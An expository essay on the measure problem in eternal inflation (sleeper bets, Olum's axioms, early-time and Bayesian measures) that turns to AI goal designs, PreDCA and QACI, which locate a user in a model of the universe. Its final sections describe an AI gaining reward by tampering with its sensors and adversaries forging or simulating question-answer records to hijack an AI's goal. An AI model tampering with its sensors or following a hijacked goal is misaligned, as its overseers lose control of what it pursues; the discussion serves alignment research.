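Guth and Vanchurin tested this with bets. A bet that pays on waking breaks even at Z to 1, while one that pays after the final alarm breaks even at 1 to 1. Suppose the sleeper pays the experimenter $1 on waking from a short sleep and receives $Z on waking from a long one. The experimenter, who stays awake, sees an even chance of gaining $1 early or losing $Z late, which looks like a bad bet. It breaks even if money in the bank grows by a factor of Z between the two payments. In general, using the cutoff's break-even odds amounts to assuming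 an interest rate equal to the growth rate of the multiverse.

People can't choose their universe by sleeping, even if waking odds can differ from a coin's odds. Guth and Vanchurin imagined someone who hopes that the Higgs particle has one of two equally likely masses, and who asks a friend to wake them quickly if an experiment finds that mass and later if it doesn't. On waking, the sleeper should expect good news at Z to 1. But at any fixed time after the later alarm, the odds are even. The sleeper has only avoided being awake for the first hour in the universe with the other mass. The cutoff gives that hour a lot of weight because many more copies of the experiment have reached it than later times.

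Guth and Vanchurin claimed only that the cutoff is consistent, not that it is correct. They conceded that their opponents had one advantage, because if time really ends, the universe is finite and its counts are unambiguous. They knew of no comparable physical mechanism that would make their own rule the right one.

### Olum's two axioms

Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, asked what any acceptable measure must do, and proposed two axioms:

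1. If an observer receives no new information between two times, the observer's probabilities should not change. This applies only if no observer can begin or cease to exist between those times. A patient who might have died in surgery does learn something by waking up.
2. Indistinguishable observers who are together should agree about the chance of anything they can all observe.

He then described an infinite universe in which no measure can satisfy both axioms. Every hour, a machine creates three identical people in an apartment, each with a hidden card. One card is blue and two are red. Each person's clock starts at 12:00, so nobody knows which batch they belong to. They can talk to each other, and they all know that exactly one of them has the blue card. By the second axiom, each person must assign a probability of 1/3 to having the blue card.

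The machine then closes the doors and rearranges the rooms in pairs. It places the two red-card holders from batch N with the blue-card holders from batches 2N − 1 and 2N, so everyone has a partner and each pair has one blue card. Time runs more slowly for people who must wait for a partner, so every clock reads 12:30 when the doors reopen. Everyone knew the plan from the start, so nobody has learned anything, and the probability stays at 1/3 under the first axiom. But the two people in each room know that exactly one of them has a blue card, so the probability must be 1/2 under the second axiom.

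A cutoff on the machine's own time gives 1/3 at 12:00 and 1/2 at 12:30, which breaks the first axiom. A cutoff that allows for each person's slowed clock gives 1/3 throughout, but it then counts some people without counting the people they are talking to.

If the universe really ended after ten batches, both axioms would hold. Of 30 people, ten would have blue cards, and 20, including those ten, would find partners. Reaching 12:30 would be evidence of having a blue card. But a finite universe needs no measure. Olum saw no reason to introduce a cutoff to handle infinity and then declare that cutoff a physical boundary, when one could equally well conclude that inflation is not eternal.

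Olum's proof covers his toy universe, but his case against eternal inflation itself is weaker because it depends on the defects of the known alternative measures. Theachine's contradiction does not require linear growth, since it also arises when the batches grow exponentially. But measures that count whole pockets can satisfy both axioms if each pocket is uniform inside, because they never cut through a life. Those measures fail for reasons already known, because they predict extreme density ripples and endless Boltzmann brains. Collisions between bubbles also make real pockets uneven.

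Olum also objected to Guth and Vanchurin's willingness to let probabilities change with time alone. Suppose a house has two doors, one of them locked. At noon, your measure gives a 99 per cent probability that the front door is the unlocked one. You know that ten seconds later it will give the same probability for the back door, though nobody touches the locks. One second after noon a tiger appears, and either door is a ten-second run away. If you run to the front, you will arrive nearly sure that it is locked. Olum took Guth and Vanchurin's approach to imply that you should run to the back, which means setting off towards a door that you believe is locked. The example shows that a person who follows their approach must sometimes act against their present beliefs. It doesn't show that the approach is inconsistent, because it still gives a definite instruction.

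| Position | Is the short sleep more likely on waking? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bousso and colleagues | Yes, because some long sleepers never wake | Time that continues forever |
| Guth and Vanchurin | Yes, because short sleepers wake sooner in a growing population | Olum's first axiom |
| Olum | No acceptable measure yet exists to say | The belief that physicists can already assign probabilities in an infinite universe |

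### Later replies

Some physicists concluded that the problem lies in global time cutoffs themselves. In *Geocentric cosmology* (2010), Noorbala and Vanchurin argued that most such cutoffs are inconsistent, and proposed replacing the infinite multiverse with a finite region around us, governed by a law that nobody has yet found. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) still presented the sleeping experiment as an argument against any measure with a geometric cutoff.

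Philosophers have questioned the demand for a single correct measure. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, start from a person's prior probabilities about what the world is like and where they are in it. At each moment, a rational person combines these priors with everything they currently know. In a finite world, the prior probability of having some property should equal the expected share of all observers' time that is spent having it.

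Infinite worlds may allow several simple ways to calculate that share. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine an endless road with a wall across it. The houses are 100 metres apart to the west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. The probability that a resident of the road lives in the west is 100/101 if we compare equal lengths of road on each side, but 1/2 if we compare equal numbers of houses. They recommend a weighted average, with more weight on simpler measures. A measure that makes our evidence extremely improbable then loses its influence when we account for that evidence. The failure of the proper-time cutoff is therefore no reason to reject eternal inflation, which would be in doubt only if every simple measure failed.

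Dorr and Arntzenius's method suggests a reply to both the sleeper and Olum's machine, though they discuss neither. Beliefs at 12:30 come from the priors and the evidence available at that time, not from the beliefs held at 12:00. The priors could therefore assign a blue card 1/3 at one clock reading and 1/2 at the other without contradiction. This reply gives up Olum's first axiom, so the tiger remains a problem. Dorr and Arntzenius also see no need for the mechanism that Guth and Vanchurin lacked. In their view, calling a measure correct is a loose way of saying that our evidence favours it, and there is no hidden fact about which measure nature follows.

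Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, examine views on which a rational person favours some possible positions in the world over others. They find that this bias, though it can keep Boltzmann brains from undermining our beliefs, creates problems for two familiar principles. One is that beliefs should match known chances, and the other, called reflection, is that they should match the beliefs one expects to hold later. A sleeper who trusts a time cutoff seems to violate the first because the coin is fair, and the second because the change in belief on waking is predictable.

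Two other replies reject assumptions that nearly everyone in the original dispute shared. *Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that rationality alone requires us to treat all our possible positions as equally likely. If that is right, the sleeper needs a further justification for reasoning as a typical waker, and the end-of-time argument needs one for treating frequencies as probabilities. Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*, accepts that pocket universes have no unique probabilities but argues that we can still reason inductively about them, using a weaker logic without probabilities.

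## Early-time measures and alternatives to counting, 2011 to 2026

*Self-Organised Localisation* points out that measures that weight by volume favour late times so strongly that practically no observer has only a finite time in their past. Yet eternal inflation must have begun a finite time ago. Some physicists have therefore asked what we should expect to see if it began only a short time ago. Others have tried to avoid counting across the whole universe.

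### What "early" is measured against

An early-time measure treats the vacua of string theory as a network and a worldline as a random walk from one vacuum to the next. Eventually, the proportions of the different vacua settle to fixed values that don't depend on where the walk began. The time this takes is called the mixing time, and "early" means well before it.

The mixing time is enormous because upward jumps in energy are rare. Khoury and Wong (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation*, estimate that from a vacuum like ours, an upward jump is slower than the reverse jump by a factor of about exp(10^123). Late-time measures depend on upward jumps to take the walk out of the longest-lived vacuum. Early-time measures can ignore these jumps, because they favour vacua that a walk can reach downhill from a high-energy start.

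An early date doesn't by itself exclude Boltzmann brains, because by most estimates a brain forms long before the mixing time of such a network. Early-time measures avoid brains only if the vacua they favour appear and then decay before a brain would form.

### Searching for the first hospitable vacuum

Denef, Douglas and colleagues (2017) began *Computational complexity of the landscape II* by asking how the universe found a vacuum with as little energy as ours. In simplified models of string theory, finding one is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Bao, Bousso and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization Algorithms and the Cosmological Constant*, made this less puzzling by showing that good algorithms vastly outperform brute force. They found a vacuum energy of about 10^−120, in natural units, in a randomly generated model with a billion dimensions.

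The measure that Denef and colleagues proposed can be stated without the puzzle:

1. Imagine a quantum computer that simulates the multiverse from a given starting state, with random outcomes wherever physics has them.
2. Use the number of operations as the clock.
3. Stop when the computer has created a vacuum and confirmed that it is hospitable, meaning that its physics allows structure, a source of energy such as stars, and some kind of chemistry.
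4. The probability of a vacuum is the chance that a run ends there.

An earliest-instance rule selects only the first match in a single history, but the measure is a probability distribution over many possible histories. Suppose the starting vacuum decays into hospitable vacuum B three times as fast as into hospitable vacuum D. The measure gives B a probability of 3/4 and D 1/4. D comes first in a quarter of possible histories, and the rule selects D with certainty when applied to any one of them.

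Denef and colleagues base the clock on a conjecture that the number of operations needed to simulate a region is proportional to its action, a quantity that physicists calculate from the region's geometry and contents. Simulating our observable universe would then take about 10^120 operations. This clock corresponds roughly to β = 2 in Linde's family, so an ordinary cutoff based on it would have an even worse youngness bias than a proper-time cutoff. The simpler versions of the search avoid that bias because, like the causal patch, they follow individual worldlines.

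A search for the first *observer* would still have a youngness problem, because it would pick whoever arose earliest in a pocket. The computer therefore looks for a hospitable vacuum, which need not contain anyone. As a result, the measure can't predict how long after the big bang we should find ourselves. An efficient computer also checks as early as possible, and an unusually large density fluctuation could make a nearly barren vacuum wrongly pass the test. Such errors should stay rare because efficient searches explore a limited volume, but Denef and colleagues concede that these errors could dominate if marginal vacua far outnumbered good ones.

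Some versions of the search also abandon any vacuum that lasts too long, which removes the late eras in which Boltzmann brains form.

The result depends heavily on the starting state. One toy model in the paper has a simple hospitable vacuum and a complicated one. Let c be the rate of jumps that change complexity, relative to ordinary decays, and let the number of vacua grow by a factor of N with each step in complexity. The table gives the odds for c = 0.01 and N = 100:

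| Measure and starting state | Odds of simple to complicated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search from a simple vacuum | 1/c | 100 to 1 |
| Search from a complicated vacuum | c/N | 1 to 10,000 |
| Late-time measure, any start | c/N | 1 to 10,000 |

Denef and colleagues argue that the true starting state was probably simple, meaning it had a short description. If simple vacua turn into one another quickly, it wouldn't matter much which of them came first. Their numerical test, on a standard model with about 500 vacua, did not support this, because the answer seemed to depend considerably on the starting vacuum. They attribute this dependence to simplifications in the model.

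### Weighting vacua by how soon they appear

Khoury (2019), in *Accessibility Measure for Eternal Inflation*, gives weight to every vacuum that a walk reaches quickly, whether or not another hospitable vacuum came first. Let 𝒯_i be the average time a walk takes to reach vacuum i, rescaled so that its lowest possible value is 1/2. In a network without terminal vacua, the probability is

$$p_i=\frac{1/\mathcal{T}_i}{\sum_k 1/\mathcal{T}_k}$$

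A vacuum with 𝒯 = 1 therefore gets ten times the weight of one with 𝒯 = 10, and many vacua can share the top weight.

Khoury describes this measure as independent of the starting state, but that independence comes from averaging over starting states, weighted by the distribution that the walk would reach at late times. Khoury argues that this choice is conservative because it puts most weight on the start from which travel takes longest, but does not claim that the measure is unique. Several definitions agree in this simple network but give different answers once terminal vacua exist.

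The measure makes unusually concrete predictions. It predicts that eternal inflation began only about 14 billion years ago, roughly the age of our pocket, and that our vacuum will last about 10^130 years. The Standard Model of particle physics gives a lifetime near 10^526 years, but the exponent is uncertain by hundreds, so the two figures differ by about two standard deviations, which is weak support for the measure. A riskier prediction is that the Large Hadron Collider will find no new particles, since new particles would probably make our vacuum stable.

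Khoury and Wong (2021), in *Early-Time Measure in Eternal Inflation*, looked for the vacua that fill the most space well before the mixing time. Such vacua should be easy to reach, appear soon and last a long time. The paper combines these requirements in a score:

$$f_i\sim\frac{\mathcal{P}_i}{\kappa_i\,\langle t_i\rangle}$$

Here 𝒫_i is the chance that a walk ever reaches vacuum i, κ_i is the vacuum's decay rate and ⟨t_i⟩ is an average arrival time. The formula doesn't fully capture the first requirement, because the paper also weights ⟨t_i⟩ by the chance of arrival. With only one possible starting vacuum, that chance cancels, so a vacuum that walks seldom reach can score as well as one they usually reach if the successful walks are equally fast.

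The score favours a small positive cosmological constant, because vacua with less energy tend to last longer and pockets with a negative constant soon collapse. The causal patch has the opposite bias. Khoury and Wong say the score's bias could explain the value we observe without appealing to observers, but only if the favoured parts of the network contain far more than 10^122 vacua.

A lifetime of 10^130 years is also short enough to prevent Boltzmann brains, even at the fastest formation rates De Simone and colleagues considered. It is far past Page's deadline, but that deadline does not apply to the early-time score, which uses shares of the original volume that do not grow with expansion.

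The measure assumes that the multiverse began in high-energy vacua. In a small two-dimensional model, Khoury and Wong moved the starting point from the centre of the network to its edge and found little change in the chance or time of arrival. This suggests that the starting point matters little within one small region, but Denef and colleagues found that results depended strongly on the starting point when there were many competing hospitable vacua.

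### Putting a prior on time

The 2022 paper replaces counting with Bayesian reasoning. We don't know when our pocket formed or which vacuum our worldline started in, so Khoury and Wong assign prior probabilities to both. All starting vacua are equally likely. For the time, they compare two hypotheses:

- Every moment since the start is equally likely.
- Later moments are more likely in proportion to the volume of space, so we almost certainly live near the cutoff.

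Under the first hypothesis, the probability of a vacuum is proportional to a sum over all routes to it. Each route contributes the probability of its starting vacuum multiplied by the probability of each step along the way. The second hypothesis gives the same formula, except that every route starts in the longest-lived vacuum. Neither result depends on the choice of clock.

The paper then estimates the probability of a vacuum like ours under each hypothesis. Under the first, the probability is roughly the fraction of all vacua that match our data. The cosmological constant alone could make this fraction about 10^−120. Under the second, the walk must probably make extra upward jumps, and the probability is at most about exp(−e^Q), with Q between roughly 10 and 100. Even for Q = 10, this limit is about 10^−9,600. If the two hypotheses start out equally plausible, the first ends up overwhelmingly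 more probable.

Khoury and Wong admit the argument has loopholes. The longest-lived vacuum might match our data, or have an easy route to one that does. Our vacuum might also be impossible to reach by going downhill, in which case the first hypothesis would do as badly as the second. Nobody knows the string landscape well enough to check.

The early date comes from the data, not from the first prior, which doesn't favour early moments. If downhill routes lead to vacua like ours, a walk follows those routes long before the mixing time. The paper concludes that we are ordinary observers and not Boltzmann brains, but it partly assumes this, because under both hypotheses we live soon after our pocket formed, before vacuum energy dominates completely. That already rules out late brains in our own pocket.

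### Typicality as a hypothesis

Treating the choice between early and late as a hypothesis follows an argument by Hartle and Srednicki. If our data occur in many places, a physical theory is not enough to predict what we should see next. We also need, for each copy of the data, the probability that it is ours. They call these probabilities a xerographic distribution. Assuming that we are typical means giving every copy the same probability, and they argue that this assumption needs testing along with the theory.

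Suppose a theory implies one ordinary observer and a million Boltzmann brains, all with our memories. The chance that our next moment is orderly is about one in a million if we are equally likely to be any of them, and close to one if we are certainly the ordinary observer. An orderly moment therefore shifts the odds toward the second assumption by a factor of about a million, without ruling out the theory.

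This weakens the case against any cosmology that predicts many Boltzmann brains, because the evidence refutes only the combination of that cosmology with typicality. But someone could protect almost any theory by choosing a convenient distribution. Preventing this requires giving contrived distributions low prior probabilities, much as Dorr and Arntzenius give more weight to simpler measures. Khoury and Wong compare only two simple candidates, so they avoid the worst of this problem.

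### Page's fading weights

Page objects to letting the distant future control the probability of what we see now. In 2010 he proposed a measure that still counts observations but gives later ones less weight. It first divides the number of observations at each moment by the volume of space, so that expansion brings no advantage. It then multiplies by 1/(1 + t²), where t is the time since the universe began, or since it bounced from an earlier contraction, in Planck units. If brains form at a constant rate Γ per unit of volume from time t₀ onwards, their total weight is

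$$\int_{t_0}^{\infty}\frac{\Gamma}{1+t^2}\,dt\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma}{t_0}$$

This is finite even though the brains never stop forming. The cost is a mild youngness bias. With the clock starting at our big bang, observers at 13 billion years get about 13 per cent more weight than observers at 13.8 billion. (Some AI designs also use weights that depend on time.)

Page's 2014 proposals instead use an average density: the number of observations in the spacetime region between the beginning and some time t, divided by the region's four-dimensional volume. One version stops the count at the time when this average is highest. If life flourishes once and then dies out, the average peaks around that era and falls as empty space accumulates. Late brains pull the average towards their own tiny density, so they can't create a higher peak.

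Both proposals need a definite beginning or bounce from which to measure time. The density rule is also harder to apply if pockets form forever, because the average might level off without a clear peak.

### One observer's quantum state

Nomura (2011), in *Physical Theories, Eternal Inflation, and Quantum Universe*, starts from what a single observer can know, which is limited to events in that observer's past light cone. Imagine sending a huge number of observers out from the same starting region. Whenever an observer's past light cone meets a set of conditions A, such as containing everything we know about our surroundings, record it. The probability of some further property B is then

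$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{N_{A\text{ and }B}}{N_A}$$

The counts are finite because a typical observer soon enters a terminal vacuum. Meeting A repeatedly is also exponentially unlikely. Time only labels points along each path, so the counts don't depend on the choice of clock.

Nomura argues that this procedure stands in for ordinary quantum probability. A tiny starting region cannot hold enough information to specify the many different universes that grow from it, so those universes must be possible outcomes of a single quantum state. On this view, the multiverse and the "many worlds" of quantum mechanics are the same thing.

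Nomura says that the framework avoids the youngness bias, Boltzmann brains and the end of time. The claim about Boltzmann brains depends partly on what A describes. A lone brain in empty space doesn't match A if A requires real stars in the past light cone, but it may match if A describes only memories. The probabilities also depend on the starting state, which requires a separate theory.

In 2022, Björn Friedrich, Arthur Hebecker and colleagues proposed a measure based on the Wheeler-DeWitt equation, which describes the quantum state of a universe without using time. They treat the region inside each de Sitter horizon as a system with finitely many states. Terminal vacua drain probability from the others, so an unchanging state needs a source to replace the loss. They take this source from theories in which universes appear out of nothing.

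Khoury and Wong noticed that the resulting measure looked very similar to theirs, although the method was quite different. A simple rate equation suggests why. Let M be the matrix of transition rates between vacua that are not terminal, f their probabilities and s a constant source. A steady state requires

$$Mf+s=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\int_0^\infty e^{Mt}s\,dt$$

The integral adds up walks that began at every time in the past with equal weight, which is the same as a flat prior on the time since the start. The integral also shows that the steady state still depends on how universes begin, through s.

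### Where the problem stands

Cosmologists have not agreed on a measure, and even the definition of eternal inflation still involves a choice of time. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) uses the number of e-folds as its clock and calls inflation eternal if the expected inflating volume never shrinks to zero. Other clocks give the same result if they differ only by a factor that depends on the field. So does a calculation that uses no clock and is based on the volume of space where inflation has ended. Physicists can therefore often agree on whether a model inflates forever while disagreeing about the probabilities it implies.

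Several recent calculations in quantum gravity suggest that a closed universe, which is finite but has no edge, has only one possible quantum state. That seems to leave no room for different experiences. In 2025, Daniel Harlow, Mykhaylo Usatyuk and Ying Zhao proposed that an observer inside such a universe can still use ordinary quantum mechanics approximately, with a number of available states that grows exponentially with the observer's complexity. Their proposal covers what one observer can describe but doesn't provide a way to compare observers in different pockets.

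## AI goals that locate their target by temporal order, 2022 to 2026

Some AI designs search a model of the universe for a single person, much as cosmologists search one for typical observers. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed one such design, PreDCA, in 2022. Tamsin Leake borrowed from PreDCA for another design, QACI, and worked out the mathematics with Julia Persson in 2023.

An AI that tries to maximise what its sensors report can do so by tampering with them, so its goal has to refer to the world that contains it. Nobody can write down everything people value, so both designs direct the AI to a person and take the goal from them. A formula that describes possible universes from the outside can't refer directly to "the user", so it needs a rule for finding the user in each one.

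Orthogonal, a research group that Leake co-founded, calls the general approach formal-goal alignment. The first half of the work is to write a mathematical goal that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it, and the second is to build an AI that accepts such a goal as input. PreDCA and QACI are mainly attempts at the first half.

Nobody could compute either formula exactly, because that would mean simulating whole universes from their beginnings. Leake replies that the AI only has to guess well. We can guess whether a boy we know is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle, even though an exact answer would require computing everything from the big bang up to the boy's thoughts.

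### PreDCA: who could have prevented the AI?

PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) uses a theory from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. A hypothesis in this theory covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs, and an operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running. *PreDCA*, Leake's summary of a talk by Kosoy, illustrates the idea with a program that tests whether 2^82,589,933 − 1 is prime. The correct answer is yes, and if the world would look different had the program's answer been no, then something in the world is running the program.

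The theory treats agents as programs too, so the same test can find them. An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have prevented the AI from ever running. This order is causal and needs no global time. Someone who lived a billion years earlier but whose signals could never reach the AI isn't a precursor. A programmer's distant ancestor may be one, but gets no priority for having come first.

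Many agents could pass this test, so PreDCA narrows the field. One filter measures how well an agent G pursues a goal U, compared with policies chosen at random:

$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\pi)\ge U(G)\,\big]$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G, then g is 10. The design subtracts the complexity of the goal from g. Otherwise a table would count as a highly capable agent whose goal is to be exactly that table. The user's g should also fall in the human range, which is meant to exclude superintelligences.

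Kosoy also suggested identifying the user as the nearest precursor. For a given time t on the AI's own timeline, the rule defines a region containing everything that the AI can affect after it starts and that can affect the AI before t. A person at the keyboard is in this region even when t is small, because they can read the AI's output and type a reply, while someone far away is in it only when t is large. The user is the precursor who enters the region at the smallest t. The rule therefore selects the first precursor able to exchange signals with the AI, as measured by the AI's own clock. The region resembles Bousso and Freivogel's causal diamond.

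PreDCA takes the user's values from the moment before the AI exists, so the AI gains nothing by changing the user later. It also guards against distant civilisations that might simulate many copies of the AI's situation, hoping the AI will conclude it is in a simulation and treat the simulators as its users. In a hypothesis where the AI is simulated this way, the simulators are precursors, and PreDCA discards any hypothesis in which a precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

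Kosoy recognised that the definition of a precursor might have serious gaps. If a person is certain to create the AI under a hypothesis, then supposing that they don't contradicts the hypothesis, and the test breaks down. Kosoy suggested that also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis might help. She also had no concrete plan for telling humans from other precursors, which she thought would need knowledge from outside computer science.

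A critic argued that even if no hypothesis contained an attacker, one might arise in the procedure that updates the AI's beliefs. Kosoy answered that the AI would use an algorithm proven, or at least conjectured, to converge on the right hypothesis. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the underlying theory, Kosoy wrote that the strongest objection was an apparent conflict between human preferences and the theory's monotonicity principle. Under this principle, roughly, running an extra computation can never make the world worse, whereas most people would prefer that a computation amounting to suffering not be run.

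### QACI: a question that nobody asked

Leake liked the idea of a precursor but worried that the search might select a nearby fly or the process of evolution. She chose to look for a string of bits, which is easier to define than an agent.

In QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), the user generates a random file of several gigabytes, called the question blob, and reads it immediately. The real file looks like noise, but if it had contained a readable question, the user would have spent about a week on it and then saved an answer. The AI's goal depends on what that answer would have been. The week comes before the AI's launch, so the AI can't influence the user during it.

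The first question is a fixed text, such as "return a good scoring of actions", because an AI that could write the questions might find one that manipulates the user into giving a convenient answer. A week is too short for this task, so the user can reply with a further question to themselves and pass on notes. Many such weeks can form a network, and if a truck hits the user in one of them, the others can continue. The network eventually produces a formula that scores the AI's possible actions. The AI then returns one high-scoring action, such as a command for a computer to run, and stops.

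To evaluate this goal, one must find the files in a model of the universe. Leake and Persson do so with four searches:

1. Choose a starting state for the universe, giving more weight to simple ones.
2. Search forwards for a state that contains the first observation blob. This is a huge file that the designers make before the question blob, and it might hold a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code and a full account of the plan.
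3. From that state, search forwards for the second observation blob, which the designers make after the question blob but before they launch the AI.
4. Search forwards from the first observation for the question blob, and accept it only if it comes before the second observation.
5. Replace the question blob with the question that the designers want to ask.
6. Run this altered universe forwards and search for the signed answer.

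The formula covers every combination of starting state and match, and weights each combination.

Step 4 needs an indirect check because a search returns only the nearest match and can't cover the interval between two points. The formula measures how strongly each of the two states belongs to the other's future, and requires the second observation to rank as later. Only step 2 searches from the beginning of the universe, while in every later search "closest in time" means soonest after a state that an earlier step supplied.

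The signature prevents step 6 from returning whichever string is easiest to find. A function generates the signature from a seed, and this function must be easy for people to compute but not for the AI or the search programs. One option is to use a function that requires a quantum computer and limit the AI to ordinary computers. Leake and Persson specify what the function must do but do not supply one.

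### Extracting and replacing a blob

All four searches use the same procedure, which considers pairs of programs. The first, f, splits a complete world-state into the blob b and a remainder τ. The second, g, combines a blob and a remainder into a world-state. The pair qualifies only if it also works for every other blob b′ of the same length. When g combines b′ with τ, f must split the result back into b′ and the same τ.

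A pair may work in many world-states. For each pair the procedure keeps only the states with the highest time weight, which should be the closest ones. In outline, the weight of a match is

$$w = K(f,g)\;\delta(\omega)\;\times\;\underset{b'}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{S(b')}{R(b')}\right]$$

K is larger for simpler programs, and δ is the time weight of the chosen state ω. S measures how much history the altered world shares with the original one. R is the total running time of the two programs, so a pair that takes twice as long gets half the weight.

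S is one reason to use a random file. If the randomness is quantum and every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, then inserting a different blob may amount to finding the branch where the file came out differently. That branch has the same history up to the moment the user generated the file.

Simplicity favours programs that read the blob from the world, because a program containing several gigabytes of data would be very complex. The searches can also share background information, such as how to read a laptop's memory from the positions of its particles, and the formula counts the complexity of that information only once. Each search then only has to specify a date and a range of memory, so the question and the answer are more likely to come from the same computer.

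Leake introduces the procedure with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A two-by-two block of live cells stays the same unless something disturbs it, so blocks can store data.

Suppose the blob is 1011. The grid stores it in a row of four widely spaced slots, where a block means 1 and an empty slot means 0, with a marker made of another stable shape to the left of the row. The row is complete at step 500. Program f finds the leftmost marker on the grid and reads the four slots beside it. Program g can put any of the 16 possible blobs into those slots without changing anything else, so the pair qualifies. To ask the question 0010, g removes the blocks from the first and fourth slots, and the grid continues running from that state.

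At step 5,000 an attacker completes a copy of the row, with its own marker, further to the left. From then on f reads the copy. But f already worked at step 500, so the rule keeps that state and ignores the copy. A different program, which reads the attacker's slots by their coordinates, first works at step 5,000. With a time weight of 1/n² at step n, the results are:

| Program | Finds 1011 at | State the rule keeps | Time weight relative to step 500 |
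|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the row beside the leftmost marker | Step 500 onwards | Step 500 | 1 |
| Reads the attacker's slots by coordinates | Step 5,000 onwards | Step 5,000 | 1/100 |
| Returns 1011 whatever the grid contains | Every step | None, because it can't read a replacement | 0 |

The rule picks the closest state separately for each pair of programs, so the attacker's copy loses most of its weight but stays in the calculation. If the two reading programs are equally simple and fast, the copy has a hundredth of the original's weight.

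A given four-bit pattern would also appear by chance all over the grid long before step 500. Leake wants such large blobs because a random gigabyte matches a given file with a probability of about 10^(−2.4 billion).

### The first instance of the AI

Before working out this procedure, Leake had considered using the AI itself as a landmark. The search would locate a question, an answer and the AI, and accept only combinations in that order. The order was causal and only had to be partial, meaning that some pairs of events could have no order.

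Causal order alone gives little protection. An AI, or aliens far away, could fill almost all of the future they can reach with fake question-answer intervals and make them as easy to find as possible. Each fake could be followed by its own copy of the AI, which would make the order correct. Leake therefore proposed finding the first instance of the AI in most of the probability mass and considering only the intervals before it.

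This filter depends on which instance came first. If one universal program ran every computation, the order in which it worked through the universes would affect which copy of the AI counted as first. For that reason, Leake thought it might be better to treat each universe as a separate program, as Solomonoff's prior does.

Leake and Persson's formula has no such filter. It relies on the second observation to place the question before the launch, and on the closest-in-time rule to exclude later fakes. They also considered tying the search to the AI's code or its chosen action, but weren't sure this would help much. In the Game of Life example, if the first AI started at step 600, the earlier filter would exclude the attacker's copy instead of leaving it a hundredth of the weight.

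### Naive and adversarial mislocations

Leake distinguishes two ways of selecting the wrong thing. In a naive mislocation, the programs pick out a match that nobody arranged, and inserting a new question there produces garbage. Her examples include "boltzmann blobs", which are chance matches analogous to Boltzmann brains. In an adversarial mislocation, an agent has arranged the match to control the AI.

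Leake hopes that naive mislocations are "not a huge deal", because the formula averages the scores from all locations and the errors should cancel. Suppose the right location has 1 per cent of the weight, a million unrelated wrong ones share the rest equally, and every score lies between 0 and 1. The right location can then raise a good action's average score above a bad one's by up to 0.01. The random errors in the average have a standard deviation of no more than 0.0005, so the right location usually determines which action scores higher.

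The cancellation depends on the wrong locations being numerous and unrelated. A single wrong location with 2 per cent of the weight could influence the AI's choice more than the right one does. The AI also searches an enormous number of actions for the highest score, which tends to select actions whose scores are high because of errors.

The formula also makes naive mislocations more serious because, for each location of the question, Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the answers to add up to 1. This is meant to keep a hypothesis from losing weight merely because its answers are hard to find. But the rescaling also applies to a wrong location whose future contains a validly signed answer only through an extraordinary accident, so that answer counts as much as a real one from an equally weighted location.

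Leake expects adversarial mislocations to be harder to handle. They could come from alien superintelligences or from AIs built on Earth, including ones QACI itself produces. Besides the closest-in-time rule, she hopes the users inside QACI will devise a decision theory that removes the danger. She and Persson also suggest replacing the average with Rose bargaining, a method of combining goals that is supposed to prevent anyone from gaining by making threats. They mark this part of the formula as uncertain.

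Leake worries most about quantum branches. If every outcome of a random process happens somewhere, aliens who generate random files will produce any given blob in some branch. She asked for someone who understands physics better to work out whether this would let the aliens forge the observations and take over the search.

### A weight for each step of computation

The weights over time have to add up to a finite total, even if the universe runs forever. Leake calls the quantity they measure "realityfluid", meaning how real something is or how much it matters. She imagines everything that exists as the output of one program and gives step n of the computation a weight near 1/n². Multiplying 1/n² by 6/π² makes the total exactly 1.

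A weight of 2^−n would also have a finite total, but Leake thinks it falls too fast. Under that rule, step 1,000 gets about 10^−301 of the total, compared with 6 × 10^−7 under the inverse square. She argues from complexity theory that a computation taking polynomially many steps amounts to doing something, while one taking exponentially many is more like getting a result out of nowhere. So she wants to reserve exponentially small weights for things that effectively don't exist. Other formulas would work too, and she chose the inverse square because it is simple.

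Page's fading weights also fall as the inverse square of time, but Leake counts steps of computation, which need not advance at the same rate as time inside the universe. For example, to compute a universe with continuous quantities, her program runs it for one step at one binary digit of precision, then for two steps at two digits, and so on.

In later comments, Leake applied the weights to her own place in the world. A program for an endlessly growing Game of Life might contain infinitely many copies of her, and weighting the program doesn't determine which copy she is likely to be. Another writer had suggested giving more weight to locations whose index numbers have short descriptions. Leake preferred to number the locations and weight each by the inverse square of its number, which she found simpler.

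She also found a conflict with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If the number of branches doubles at every step, an ordinary computer needs about 2^N operations to bring them all to step N. Everyone in those branches exists exponentially late in the computation and so has almost no weight, which would make existing at all evidence against many worlds. A Game of Life program that generated every possible brain state would also reach hers exponentially late. She would then have no strong reason to think she lived in the quantum universe rather than being one of these accidental copies.

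Leake and Persson had avoided this problem by running their model on a quantum computer, which follows all the branches at once. In the later comments, Leake said she had no idea what it would mean to exist in one of those branches.

### Objections and replies

One reader of Leake's dialogue objected that nobody can simply decide on weights of 1/n², and that a preference for simplicity is not a mathematical justification. A character in the dialogue already concedes part of this, saying that at some point you have to pick something. Another reader argued that all quantum branches are equally real, so a weight that gives good predictions need not measure how real anything is. Leake asked how we could discover such weights except from what we should expect to observe. The reader thought that any choice of weights reflects a preference. If so, the choice of which matches matter to the AI is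 also partly a preference.

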